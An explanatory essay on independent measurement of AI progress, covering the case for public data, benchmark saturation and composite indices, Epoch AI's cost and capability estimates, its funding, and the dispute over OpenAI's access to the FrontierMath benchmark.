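# Independent data on AI progress, public understanding and the limits of transparency

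## The argument for public data on AI progress

Independent analysis of artificial intelligence is the measurement of AI systems by organisations that do not develop them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the most capable systems, test them in house and decide which results to publish. Outside organisations run their own tests, collect prices, count chips and data centres, and publish much of what they find online. "Independent" refers only to who does the measuring, and the funding may come from a donor, a client, a government or an AI company.

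Transparency means making information about AI systems, or about the companies that build them, available to people outside those companies. It is broader than disclosure, which is information that a company itself publishes or hands over, by choice or because a law requires it. Outsiders who test a model that anyone can use add to transparency without any disclosure by the company.

The best-known producers of public data on AI are:

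- Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that keeps databases of models, chips and data centres and runs its own tests of new models;
- Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models on quality, price and speed;
- Arena, a company that ranks models by the votes of users who compare two anonymous answers;
- METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own;
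- the AI Index at Stanford University, a yearly compilation of data on AI;
- the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, some of them before the public can use them.

### From knowing more to choosing better

Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), an essay by its director, Jaime Sevilla, makes the plainest case for this work. By default, Sevilla writes, most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely with the technology, while policymakers, journalists, other industries and outside researchers get "a limited and delayed view". He claims that if people collectively know more about AI, they will make better decisions on average. He expects to disagree with some of the decisions the data inform, but thinks the data are worth publishing anyway.

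It is plausible that AI developers hold important information that the public lacks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review to which over 100 experts contributed, notes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, draws a parallel with energy companies, which did not fully share what they knew about climate effects with policymakers or the public. Public information can also be out of date, even when people try hard to keep up. The international report came out in February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025, a gap of about two months in a field where new models appear every few weeks.

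The claim that public data lead to better decisions needs more argument. In a closing passage on "the value of shared understanding", Bengio and colleagues write that the choices of developers, governments, institutions and communities will shape the course of AI, and that common evidence helps to make those choices well informed. Governments with different values can then act differently on the same facts. Such evidence is especially needed because of what they call the evidence dilemma: a government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Better data can shorten the wait for that evidence, though they cannot remove the dilemma.

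Bommasani and colleagues make the same inference about disclosure, that shared understanding grows and better decisions become possible when developers publish information. They are more guarded than Sevilla, treating transparency as a means that is often insufficient unless outsiders can verify what companies say, and they concede that its effects are diffuse and hard to measure. Sevilla's essay does not demonstrate the effects of public data either. It names clients, including the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has repeatedly hired Epoch AI to inform policy, but it does not trace any particular decision to the data.

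Between a measurement and a better decision, five things have to happen:

1. Somebody measures the thing well.
2. They publish the result.
3. The result reaches people who have a decision to make.
4. Those people understand it.
5. Somebody does something different because of it.

A measurement changes something only if all five steps succeed, which is less likely than it looks. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently, only about a third of measurements would change anything (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real probabilities are unknown, and the steps are surely not independent. But the calculation shows how an organisation can do every visible part of its job well and still have little effect.

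There is also a gap after the fifth step, because a different decision is not necessarily a better one, and people disagree about what would be better. The same chart might lead a minister to regulate and a company to hire more engineers because a rival has pulled ahead. On its mission page, *Making sense of AI*, Epoch AI promises a shared scientific foundation "neutral to any specific agenda", and Sevilla writes that as an organisation it takes no side on whether advancing AI will benefit society. That neutrality lets people who distrust one another use the same data. It also means that the argument, as Epoch AI states it, supports *informed* conduct, and would need a further premise about what the people who receive the information want in order to support *responsible* conduct.

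### What a measurement looks like

Most public claims about AI progress concern capability, meaning what a system can do, as shown by its performance on tasks. Capability is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. To illustrate how benchmarks work and become less useful over time, suppose three models take two tests, one of 100 school arithmetic questions and one of 100 olympiad problems.

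| | School arithmetic | Olympiad problems | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 2 | 32 |
| Model B | 97 | 11 | 54 |
| Model C | 98 | 48 | 73 |

The arithmetic test separates A from the other two but doesn't separate B from C. They are one point apart, and chance alone produces gaps of that size. If a model answers a share *p* of 100 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/100, which is about 1.7 points for B, 1.4 for C and 2.2 for the difference between them. This problem is called saturation, when the best systems score so high on a benchmark that it no longer distinguishes them. The olympiad problems put B and C 37 points apart with a standard error of about 6, a gap too large to attribute to chance. Test-makers respond to saturation by writing harder tests, which later saturate too.

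The last column is a composite index, one number that combines a system's scores on several benchmarks. It is convenient, but someone has to choose how much weight each benchmark gets. The simple average puts C 19 points ahead of B. If arithmetic gets three quarters of the weight, B scores 75.5 and C scores 85.5, so the lead shrinks to 10. The right weighting depends on what the reader wants a model for, and no fact about the models settles it.

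A benchmark can also mislead even when the scoring is accurate. If the questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well on problems it has in effect seen before, which Bengio and colleagues list as data contamination. They also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. The first of the five steps therefore requires both careful marking and a test that is relevant to something somebody needs to know.

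### Information that enters a decision

Governments acted on the same argument in other fields long before AI. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, compared eighteen policies that compel companies or public bodies to publish specific facts, from company accounts to toxic chemical releases. They started as sceptics and ended as what they call pragmatists, because some of the policies were costly failures and others clearly worked. The successful policies all provided information that fitted into decisions people were already making.

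Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are a prominent example of public disclosure. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display a letter from A to C in the window, based on their latest hygiene inspection. People choosing where to eat can see the grade without looking anything up, and they know from school what a C means. Early research found that high-graded restaurants gained revenue, C-graded restaurants lost it, hygiene improved and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell.

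The finding about illness did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined it in 2019 with better data. A large salmonella outbreak, which began before the grades and also struck neighbouring counties, accounted for the key result. The most famous success in the field still provides evidence that diners and restaurateurs responded to letter grades in restaurant windows, but whether fewer people fell ill is an open question.

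*Full Disclosure* distinguishes between policies that have *effects* and policies that are *effective*. A policy has effects when people change what they do because of the information. It is effective only when the organisations under scrutiny respond in a way that advances the policy's aim. For example, if a biscuit label meant to improve heart health leads shoppers to buy a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has had an effect without achieving its aim.

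Fung and colleagues list three conditions for people to use information in a decision. They must think it will help them get something they want, it must fit how, when and where they make choices, and they must be able to understand it. Safety sheets for workplace chemicals do badly on all three. In one study, workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained, and even a worker who understands everything may find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to buy a different solvent. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US government introduced in 2002 reached almost everybody but left millions unsure what to do at each colour. The alerts completed the first three of the five steps but failed at the fourth and fifth. Fung (2013) later added that social, political and economic structures should allow people to act on what they learn.

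The lessons apply only partly to AI. *Full Disclosure* is about facts that the law requires organisations to disclose, whereas Epoch AI and Arena have no power to compel anyone. Restaurant grades are the closest parallel because an outside inspector does the measuring, but the inspector can enter the kitchen and the law requires the restaurant to display the result on its door.

### Five audiences

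Public data on AI reach people who face very different decisions, and the three conditions suggest where the data should be most useful.

The case for public data is easiest to make for buyers. A firm that wants a model for its customer-service software has to pick one anyway, already cares about price and quality, and can often switch if it chooses badly. A comparison of models by price and score gives it information it already wants. The remaining danger is that the score doesn't reflect how well a model does the firm's own work.

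Governments also make decisions, but less often. Bommasani and colleagues name three ways a government can use information about AI: to check what it buys, to design policy, and to direct its limited enforcement staff to the right targets. Timing matters a great deal for policy design, because a dataset that arrives a month after the vote is of no use to the people who drafted the bill. This may be why Epoch AI also sells commissioned research and says it prefers partners who are about to make important decisions, especially in government. Some of that work has to stay private, which conflicts slightly with a mission of public knowledge, though Sevilla calls such cases exceptions and says the fees subsidise the public work.

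Researchers' use of public data is easy to observe because they cite their sources. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wished to. Citing Epoch AI among other sources, he notes that most AI chips, weighted by performance, are now in relatively few large data centres, which would make them easier to track. Here published data inform an argument about policy, though that is still far from government action.

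AI companies also read the data. They already know their own systems, so they gain information about their rivals and a common standard for comparison. They can use it to find weaknesses, decide where to spend, or advertise. Google is among Epoch AI's clients. Data published for the public good therefore also reaches developers, who may be the readers best equipped to act on it.

The conditions are hardest to meet for the general public, in whose name much of this happens. People vote, choose what to study, and decide whether to trust a chatbot with a medical question. A chart of benchmark scores doesn't directly help with any of those decisions. Most people will meet the data, if at all, through a journalist, a campaigner or a teacher. *Full Disclosure* notes that an agent sometimes makes decisions or applies pressure on other people's behalf, as community groups do with banks, and that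 the information then has to suit the agent's routine. Bommasani and colleagues similarly argue for publishing to everybody because reporters, scholars, campaign groups and citizens often notice the harm a technology does before a government with limited resources does. *Transparent to whom*, a paper on accountability for algorithms, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience. On that view, a dataset with no competent and motivated readers has not really got past the second step, however many people could download it.

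### Whether openness earns trust

Supporters of public information often also expect it to build public trust. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, writes in a foreword to the international review that the effort towards a shared understanding of AI will build trust and enable adoption. This comes close to assuming that public doubt comes from a lack of knowledge. Bommasani and colleagues also expect shared visibility to produce public trust.

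The philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed this link two decades earlier. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, she observes that trust "seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced". This is weak evidence that transparency reduces trust, because elsewhere in the lectures she says there is no very good evidence that trust has declined. She argues that polls record what people say about trust, and that people go on relying on the doctors and water companies they claim to distrust.

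Her account of the mechanism is much stronger. She argues that openness destroys secrecy but need not reduce deception, which is what really damages trust. People who know that everything they write will become public may massage the truth, as when a head teacher writes a bland and uninformative reference. Readers, meanwhile, face a flood of unsorted claims, and having somebody sort them helps only if readers already trust that person. Information is more useful when readers can check it by tracing it to a source whose reliability they can test. Finding the same figure in several newspapers doesn't confirm it if the newspapers copied it from one another.

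A practical standard for AI data is that organisations publish their questions, methods, funding and errors, so that readers can check the results rather than take a league table on trust. But published benchmark questions can end up in training data, which can ruin the test. Producers therefore have to choose between doubts about a test that outsiders can't fully check and doubts about scores that may reflect training on the questions.

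*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, argues that people who call for transparency sometimes confuse seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One of the ten limitations it identifies in the ideal of transparency is that transparency can be disconnected from power, so exposing a problem achieves little if nobody who sees it can impose a consequence. Even a precise and honest measurement of what a model can do shows readers only how it performs, and may leave them with no idea why it behaves as it does and no means of changing it.

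### How measuring changes behaviour

Publishing a measurement can also change what is being measured, because people and organisations tend to behave differently when someone is measuring them. This tendency is called reactivity. The standard account is "Rankings and Reactivity", a 2007 study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, which identifies two mechanisms. First, a ranking can be self-fulfilling, because a school that drops a few places attracts weaker applicants and then deserves its lower place. Second, a ranking reduces different qualities to one number, and people then focus on that number and neglect whatever the formula left out. Schools responded by moving money towards what the rankings counted, redefining jobs around it, and gaming the figures.

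A ranking can have this effect even if nobody believes in it. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes educators who mostly criticise the methods of the *U.S. News & World Report* tables and resent their influence, but still cannot ignore what a change of rank does to applications. Responses in the schools range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. O'Neill gives a British example, in which schools have reason to choose an examination board that sets easier papers even if its syllabus is worse.

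Readers are unlikely to solve the problem by giving up rankings. Esposito and Stark note in *What's Observed in a Rating?* that ratings grow more influential even as critics call them simplistic, inaccurate and subjective, and argue that they appeal to people because they offer orientation under uncertainty. A manager who has an afternoon to choose among forty models will use a league table. The risk of gaming is not a conclusive argument for secrecy either. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* that organisations which cite gaming or trade secrets to justify opacity may be hiding self-serving behaviour.

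Reactivity is also what supporters of public data hope for. The Los Angeles grades were supposed to make restaurateurs react, and they did so by cleaning their kitchens. Much depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also does what the public wants. With a hygiene inspection, it largely does. With an AI benchmark, it may not, because a company can tune its model to the test. There is also a second problem, which has no counterpart in the restaurant trade. Even if the benchmark is excellent and nobody cheats, a developer that wants to climb the table must build a more capable system sooner than its rivals do. Some readers of the table will welcome that, but others wanted the data because they were worried about that kind of progress.

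## Epoch AI's figures on what AI costs and can do

Epoch AI cannot force companies to disclose data, so it builds most of its databases from public information from companies, governments and traders. The databases list more than 3,200 AI models going back to 1950, over 500 clusters of AI chips and more than 170 kinds of chip. They also cover chip sales, data centres, company finances and benchmark scores. Anyone may download the files and reuse them with credit.

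### Documents, permits and satellite images

The database records the amount of computation used to train many models. Some developers publish that figure, while others publish only the size of the model and the amount of training text. Those two numbers are enough for a fair estimate, because training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. When a company publishes neither number, the estimate relies on guesses about how many chips it used, how fast they are and how long they ran.

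Data centres are harder to keep secret because their builders need permits and satellites photograph the sites during construction. Epoch AI uses permits and satellite images to estimate a site's power supply, computing capacity and construction timetable. Its estimates for the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle are 1.1 gigawatts of power, a cost of $35 billion and computing capacity equivalent to 700,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit. That is about 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a ratio readers can compare with the chip's published specifications. Such entries go out of date quickly. The same overview ranks New Carlisle as the largest known AI data centre, while a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest.

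Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes how Epoch AI's economists compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia from April 2024 to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The gap is consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion in chips, though Stewart adds that it does not prove smuggling.

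Epoch AI mostly expresses uncertainty as 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten if the assumptions behind them hold. For example, it estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with an interval from fourfold to sixfold. Because growth compounds, this seemingly narrow interval becomes a range of about 1,000-fold to 7,800-fold over five years.

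Epoch AI runs most models several times in its own tests and plots one standard error either side of the mean. These error bars cover chance variation between runs and little else. Anthropic reported 65% for its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, plus or minus 3. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, such as the wording of the prompt, but it could not find the exact cause because companies often don't report their settings.

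### The falling price of a fixed performance

Epoch AI's most quoted result of 2026 concerns the price for a given performance, meaning the lowest price at which any available model reaches a fixed benchmark score. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, working with Luke Emberson, estimated that this price has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a benchmark and a score, such as 75% on GPQA Diamond.
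2. At each date, find the cheapest model on sale that reaches the score, and note its cost per question.
3. Fit a trend to the percentage fall in that cost.
4. Repeat for other scores and benchmarks, five benchmarks in all, and combine the results.

A model that costs a tenth as much but scores 74% doesn't count at step 2. A model with a low price per token can still have a high cost per question, because it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

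The combined result is a 47% fall in price each quarter, which leaves the price after a year at about a thirteenth of what it was (0.53^4 ≈ 0.079). *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a shorter account of the work, breaks this average down by subject, with prices falling 7- to 10-fold a year for puzzles based on games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

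Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a much steeper case. A model in OpenAI's o3 series, which they date to January 2025, reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, which did as well for 0.04 cents a question. These rounded prices imply a 750-fold fall; Roodman and Bye give 725-fold, presumably from unrounded prices. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold (13^1.5) in 18 months, so the fall in this case was about 15 times as large.

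The o3 example and the 13-fold average differ mostly because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competitors catch up and the technology improves. The o3 example starts when the score was first reached, while the average also includes levels of performance that had been on sale for years. The last column below shows what each rate would produce if it lasted 18 months.

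| Stage | Fall per quarter | Fall per year | Fall over 18 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level newly reached | 66% | 75-fold | 650-fold |
| Average | 47% | 13-fold | 47-fold |
| Two years later | 32% | 4.7-fold | 10-fold |

Even the fastest rate, sustained for the whole period, would produce less than a 725-fold fall. If the rate slowed steadily from the top row's value to the bottom row's over two years, the fall after 18 months would be roughly 140-fold, leaving a factor of about five unexplained.

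A price cut may explain it. Luna went on sale on 9 July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By the end of the month, OpenAI had cut both prices to a fifth (Willison, 2026). If the 0.04 cents reflects the reduced prices, Luna cost about 0.2 cents a question at launch, and the cost had fallen about 145-fold by then. That is close to 140, but the match may be luck, since the steady slowdown is only an assumption. Still, a single pricing decision three weeks after launch can change a headline figure by a factor of five.

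Both figures can be right because they measure different things. The 13-fold figure better describes the average fall in the price of a fixed standard. A buyer who wants something only the newest models can do might expect a steeper fall in the first year, while a buyer whose needs were met two years ago might expect a much gentler one. This distinction is easy to miss. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, a post on a popular blog, the economist Tabarrok (2026) gave the 725-fold fall as an example of the 13-fold trend and did not mention the slowdown.

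The comparison with other technologies is weaker than the trend itself. Roodman and Bye find that AI is getting cheaper four times faster than DNA sequencing did and 18 times faster than lithium batteries. But the AI series covers only five years, and the first two rest on what they call coarser evidence. The battery series covers 33 years and the electricity series about 80. The difference in length matters because a technology's price usually falls faster in its best five years than it does on average over several decades.

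### Why other estimates differ

An earlier Epoch AI study of six benchmarks found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. That study used prices per token, so it did not count the extra tokens that reasoning models consume. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which drew on Epoch AI's own benchmark data, found a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

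Zhu (2026) found a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence*, an attempt to build the kind of price index that a statistical agency might adopt. Zhu matched 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models with benchmark scores, using data mostly from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI. After adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, so they roughly halved each year. The usual official method, which follows the price of each product over time, shows a fall of only about 10% a year. It misses most of the change because AI companies tend to release a better model at the old price rather than discount the old model.

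Zhu's halving of prices and Roodman's 13-fold fall are compatible, because Zhu's index covers the whole market while Roodman tracks only the cheapest model that is good enough. A firm that keeps the same quality standard and switches supplier whenever a cheaper model appears will save closer to Roodman's figure, though most firms probably don't switch that often.

Falling prices also don't show how much costs have fallen. Nils H. Lehr, commenting under the summary by Roodman and Bye, asked how much of the fall comes from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. The question is fair in the case of Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by 80%. In the passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI credits one set of software improvements with reducing its serving costs by 20%, which cannot explain the whole cut. Other engineering gains, a thinner margin or competition must account for the rest, and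 list prices don't show how much each contributed.

### Cheaper answers and larger bills

Total spending on AI is rising even though the price of a given level of performance is falling rapidly. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This is partly because each generation of models costs more to train than the last, as the computation used for leading language models grows about fivefold a year and chips get cheaper far more slowly.

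The other part of the cost is use, and people disagree about where it is heading. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that developers are running out of room to improve models through more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On his account, they will then have to get further progress by letting models think for longer, and customers will pay for that thinking every time they use the model. In a reply published by Epoch AI, one of its researchers accepts that these costs can be high in the short run but doubts that they persist, because the price of reaching any given capability falls so fast.

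The reply holds for any task that stays the same. It applies less to a customer who always wants the newest capability, because that customer moves on to a more expensive task each time the last one becomes cheap. Zhu's data provide tentative evidence of this. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. The evidence covers only a short period, as Artificial Analysis began publishing token use per task in mid-2026. Still, a finance minister who budgets on the claim that AI gets 13 times cheaper every year may set aside too little.

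### One scale for many tests

The price estimate requires a benchmark that still separates models, and most benchmarks saturate within a few years. To address this, Epoch AI launched a composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in October 2025. The ECI estimates the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together, instead of averaging scores with hand-picked weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles how examiners compare students who took different exams.

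This is possible because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests. Suppose model X has taken tests 1 and 2, and model Y has taken tests 2 and 3. Their results on test 2 show which model is stronger and by how much. That gives an idea of how test 1 compares with test 3, although no model took both. With hundreds of models and dozens of tests, a statistical fit finds the values that best match all the scores.

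The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has three ingredients, the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D* and the benchmark's slope *α*:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. Two real benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 145.4, show how much it matters:

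| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models sharply, but only if their capability is close to its difficulty. WeirdML does so more gently over a wider range.

Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). On a benchmark where Astra should score 50%, a five-point lead implies a score of about 74% if the benchmark's slope matches ARC-AGI's and 60% if it matches WeirdML's. According to Epoch AI, five points at the time of the launch also roughly corresponded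 to a doubling of the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts.

A model can lead the index overall but trail in a particular subject. When Astra came out, it led the index with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee calculated separate scores from subsets of the tests, and Fable 5.1 led on software by 167 to 164. A software firm choosing between the two by the general index would have picked the one that scored lower on software.

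Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 by November. Epoch AI fits all results together, so a new result can shift a model's score even when nobody has retested that model. Epoch AI also changed its method that month to get better-justified uncertainty ranges and to compare models directly (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method produces a probability distribution for each model's capability. Epoch AI used these distributions to calculate a 72% probability that Astra was more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it was more capable than Fable 5.1. The old method could not produce such probabilities. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

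Those probabilities depend on the assumptions behind the fit. Less than two weeks after the change, Tim H (2026) criticised one of them in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The new method can't handle a perfect score, so Epoch AI records 100% as 99.9%. The exact cut-off can affect the estimates because the curve is almost flat at the top. With ARC-AGI's slope, a model needs to be 22 points above a benchmark's difficulty to have an expected score of 99%, and 33 points above it for 99.9%. A model's other results will dampen the effect.

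The quality of the scores is another problem. Epoch AI acknowledges that companies may report only flattering results and may tune models to well-known tests, and it tries to reduce these biases by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. Zhu classified the scores in a dataset drawn from Epoch AI's collection and found that 23% came from Epoch AI, 34% from outside leaderboards, 26% from the models' developers and 17% from sources he could not identify. He then built his own capability scale and removed the benchmarks that showed signs of leaked questions. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the gaps between them changed enough to alter his price index by half a log point a year. Zhu's scale is not the ECI, but it relies on much the same scores. Readers can therefore trust the order of models more than the distances between them, which is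 a problem for the ECI because its main attraction is that those distances are meaningful.

### Who pays, and who uses the data

Most of Epoch AI's funding comes from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since June 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The $48 million is roughly 96% of all the listed donations that carry an amount. Epoch AI also discloses that it earns fees from investors, the EU's AI Office and four leading AI companies, including OpenAI, which paid for Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath, and that it invests part of its funds in AI and chip stocks, which gives it a small stake in the industry it measures.

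Epoch AI also has a rule against lobbying or recommending policies, although it may point out what a policy would do. Its own example is a hypothetical law that applies to models above some threshold of training computation. Epoch AI might estimate how many developers the law would cover and note that lawmakers who want to cover only a few must raise the threshold, but it would not say whether they should cover only a few.

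The rule seems to earn trust. In its impact report for 2025, Epoch AI (2026) quotes Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, who calls the organization "highly trusted by all camps" and says that people in Washington don't suspect it of motivated reasoning. According to the report, Epoch AI had 987,000 website users, more than four times as many as the year before, and 107 notable mentions in the media and in reports, including a Federal Reserve note and a study by the International Energy Agency. Its staff briefed members of the US Congress, congressional aides and the British government's AI directorate.

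These figures are good evidence that the data reached people, including some with power, but weak evidence about what those people then did. A website visit may last ten seconds, and a writer may add a citation to an argument they had already settled on. The testimonials say more about decisions, but Epoch AI asked for them in a survey and chose which ones to print. For instance, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center used the database of chip clusters in a report on Germany's computing strategy, which he says "informed conversations with senior policymakers", but he doesn't say whether the conversations changed the strategy.

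Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient Giving's AI governance programme, describes a more direct use. He says Epoch AI's estimates often go into the forecasts of AI progress that guide Coefficient Giving's grants. But Coefficient Giving pays most of Epoch AI's costs, and he doesn't name a grant that would have gone elsewhere without the data.

A compute threshold in a law would be a better test, because the number is public and somebody had to choose it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's database is an obvious place to look up which models exceed that threshold. This is useful to a regulator, but Epoch AI doesn't claim to have helped set the threshold, and its impact report doesn't credit the data with influencing any law, regulation or public budget.

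The clearest evidence of use comes from AI companies. Google DeepMind commissioned the research behind the ECI, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho acknowledges. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says in the impact report that the company applies the method to its unreleased models and that the results support "a wide variety of decision-making". Anthropic used a version of the method to track capabilities in its risk evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online guide to the method. Both companies applied it to models not yet available to the public, using test results that outsiders could not see.

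## FrontierMath, a mathematics test paid for by OpenAI

OpenAI pays Epoch AI for work, and Epoch AI tests OpenAI's models. The two roles overlap in FrontierMath, which Epoch AI describes as its best-known work. The benchmark has several hundred original mathematics problems, most of them kept private so that they don't leak into training data. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, according to *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* (Miller, 2026). Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate questions to problems for advanced graduate students. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in July 2025, contains research-level problems.

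A model can reason at length and run Python code to solve a FrontierMath problem. It then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, and software compares this with the stored answer. Testing is cheap because no mathematician has to grade the answers, but the test can only include problems whose answers software can check. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that questions with a short checkable answer require rather different skills from questions that ask for a proof, and proofs are most of what mathematicians publish.

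### Who paid and who could see the problems

When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. The same day, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against emailing about the problems, and most people assumed that only Epoch AI would hold the questions and run the test. A contractor complained about this in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied there that the organisation had made a mistake and should have insisted on being open with contributors. He confirmed that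 OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and said the company had agreed verbally not to train models on them.

The terms appeared in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*:

- OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark.
- OpenAI could see every problem, and every solution except those to a holdout set of 50.
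- Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 launch.

The contract kept Epoch AI from naming OpenAI publicly. Epoch AI concedes that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this.

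The holdout set also came late. Besiroglu described it as an existing safeguard, but at about the same time Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the team was still developing it and had not yet verified the 25% score. Outsiders therefore had to rely on OpenAI's word for the score. Meyer (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used the problems to train o3, but had received no answer when his article, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, appeared.

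### Two scores for o3

In Epoch AI's own test of o3, published on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), the model solved about 10% of the problems. Chance cannot explain the gap between the two scores, since the standard error of the difference is under 4 points.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists more plausible reasons. OpenAI had run the test itself, on an earlier set of 180 problems rather than 290. It may have used more computation or a better scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work. The o3 on sale was also a different, smaller model than the December version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on another benchmark. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

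Both scores may therefore be accurate, but the 25% was for a system that customers couldn't buy, and the public waited four months for an outside figure. The episode is also evidence for Epoch AI's independence, because it published a score less than half the one its own funder had advertised, within days of the product's release.

### What a holdout set can detect

If a company trains a model on the problems it can see, the model should do better on those than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has published this comparison for two later OpenAI models, in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

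| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, the opposite of what training on the answers would produce. On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but the standard error of that difference is about 7.5 points, so it could easily be chance. With only 53 held-out problems, an unfair advantage would have to reach about 15 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

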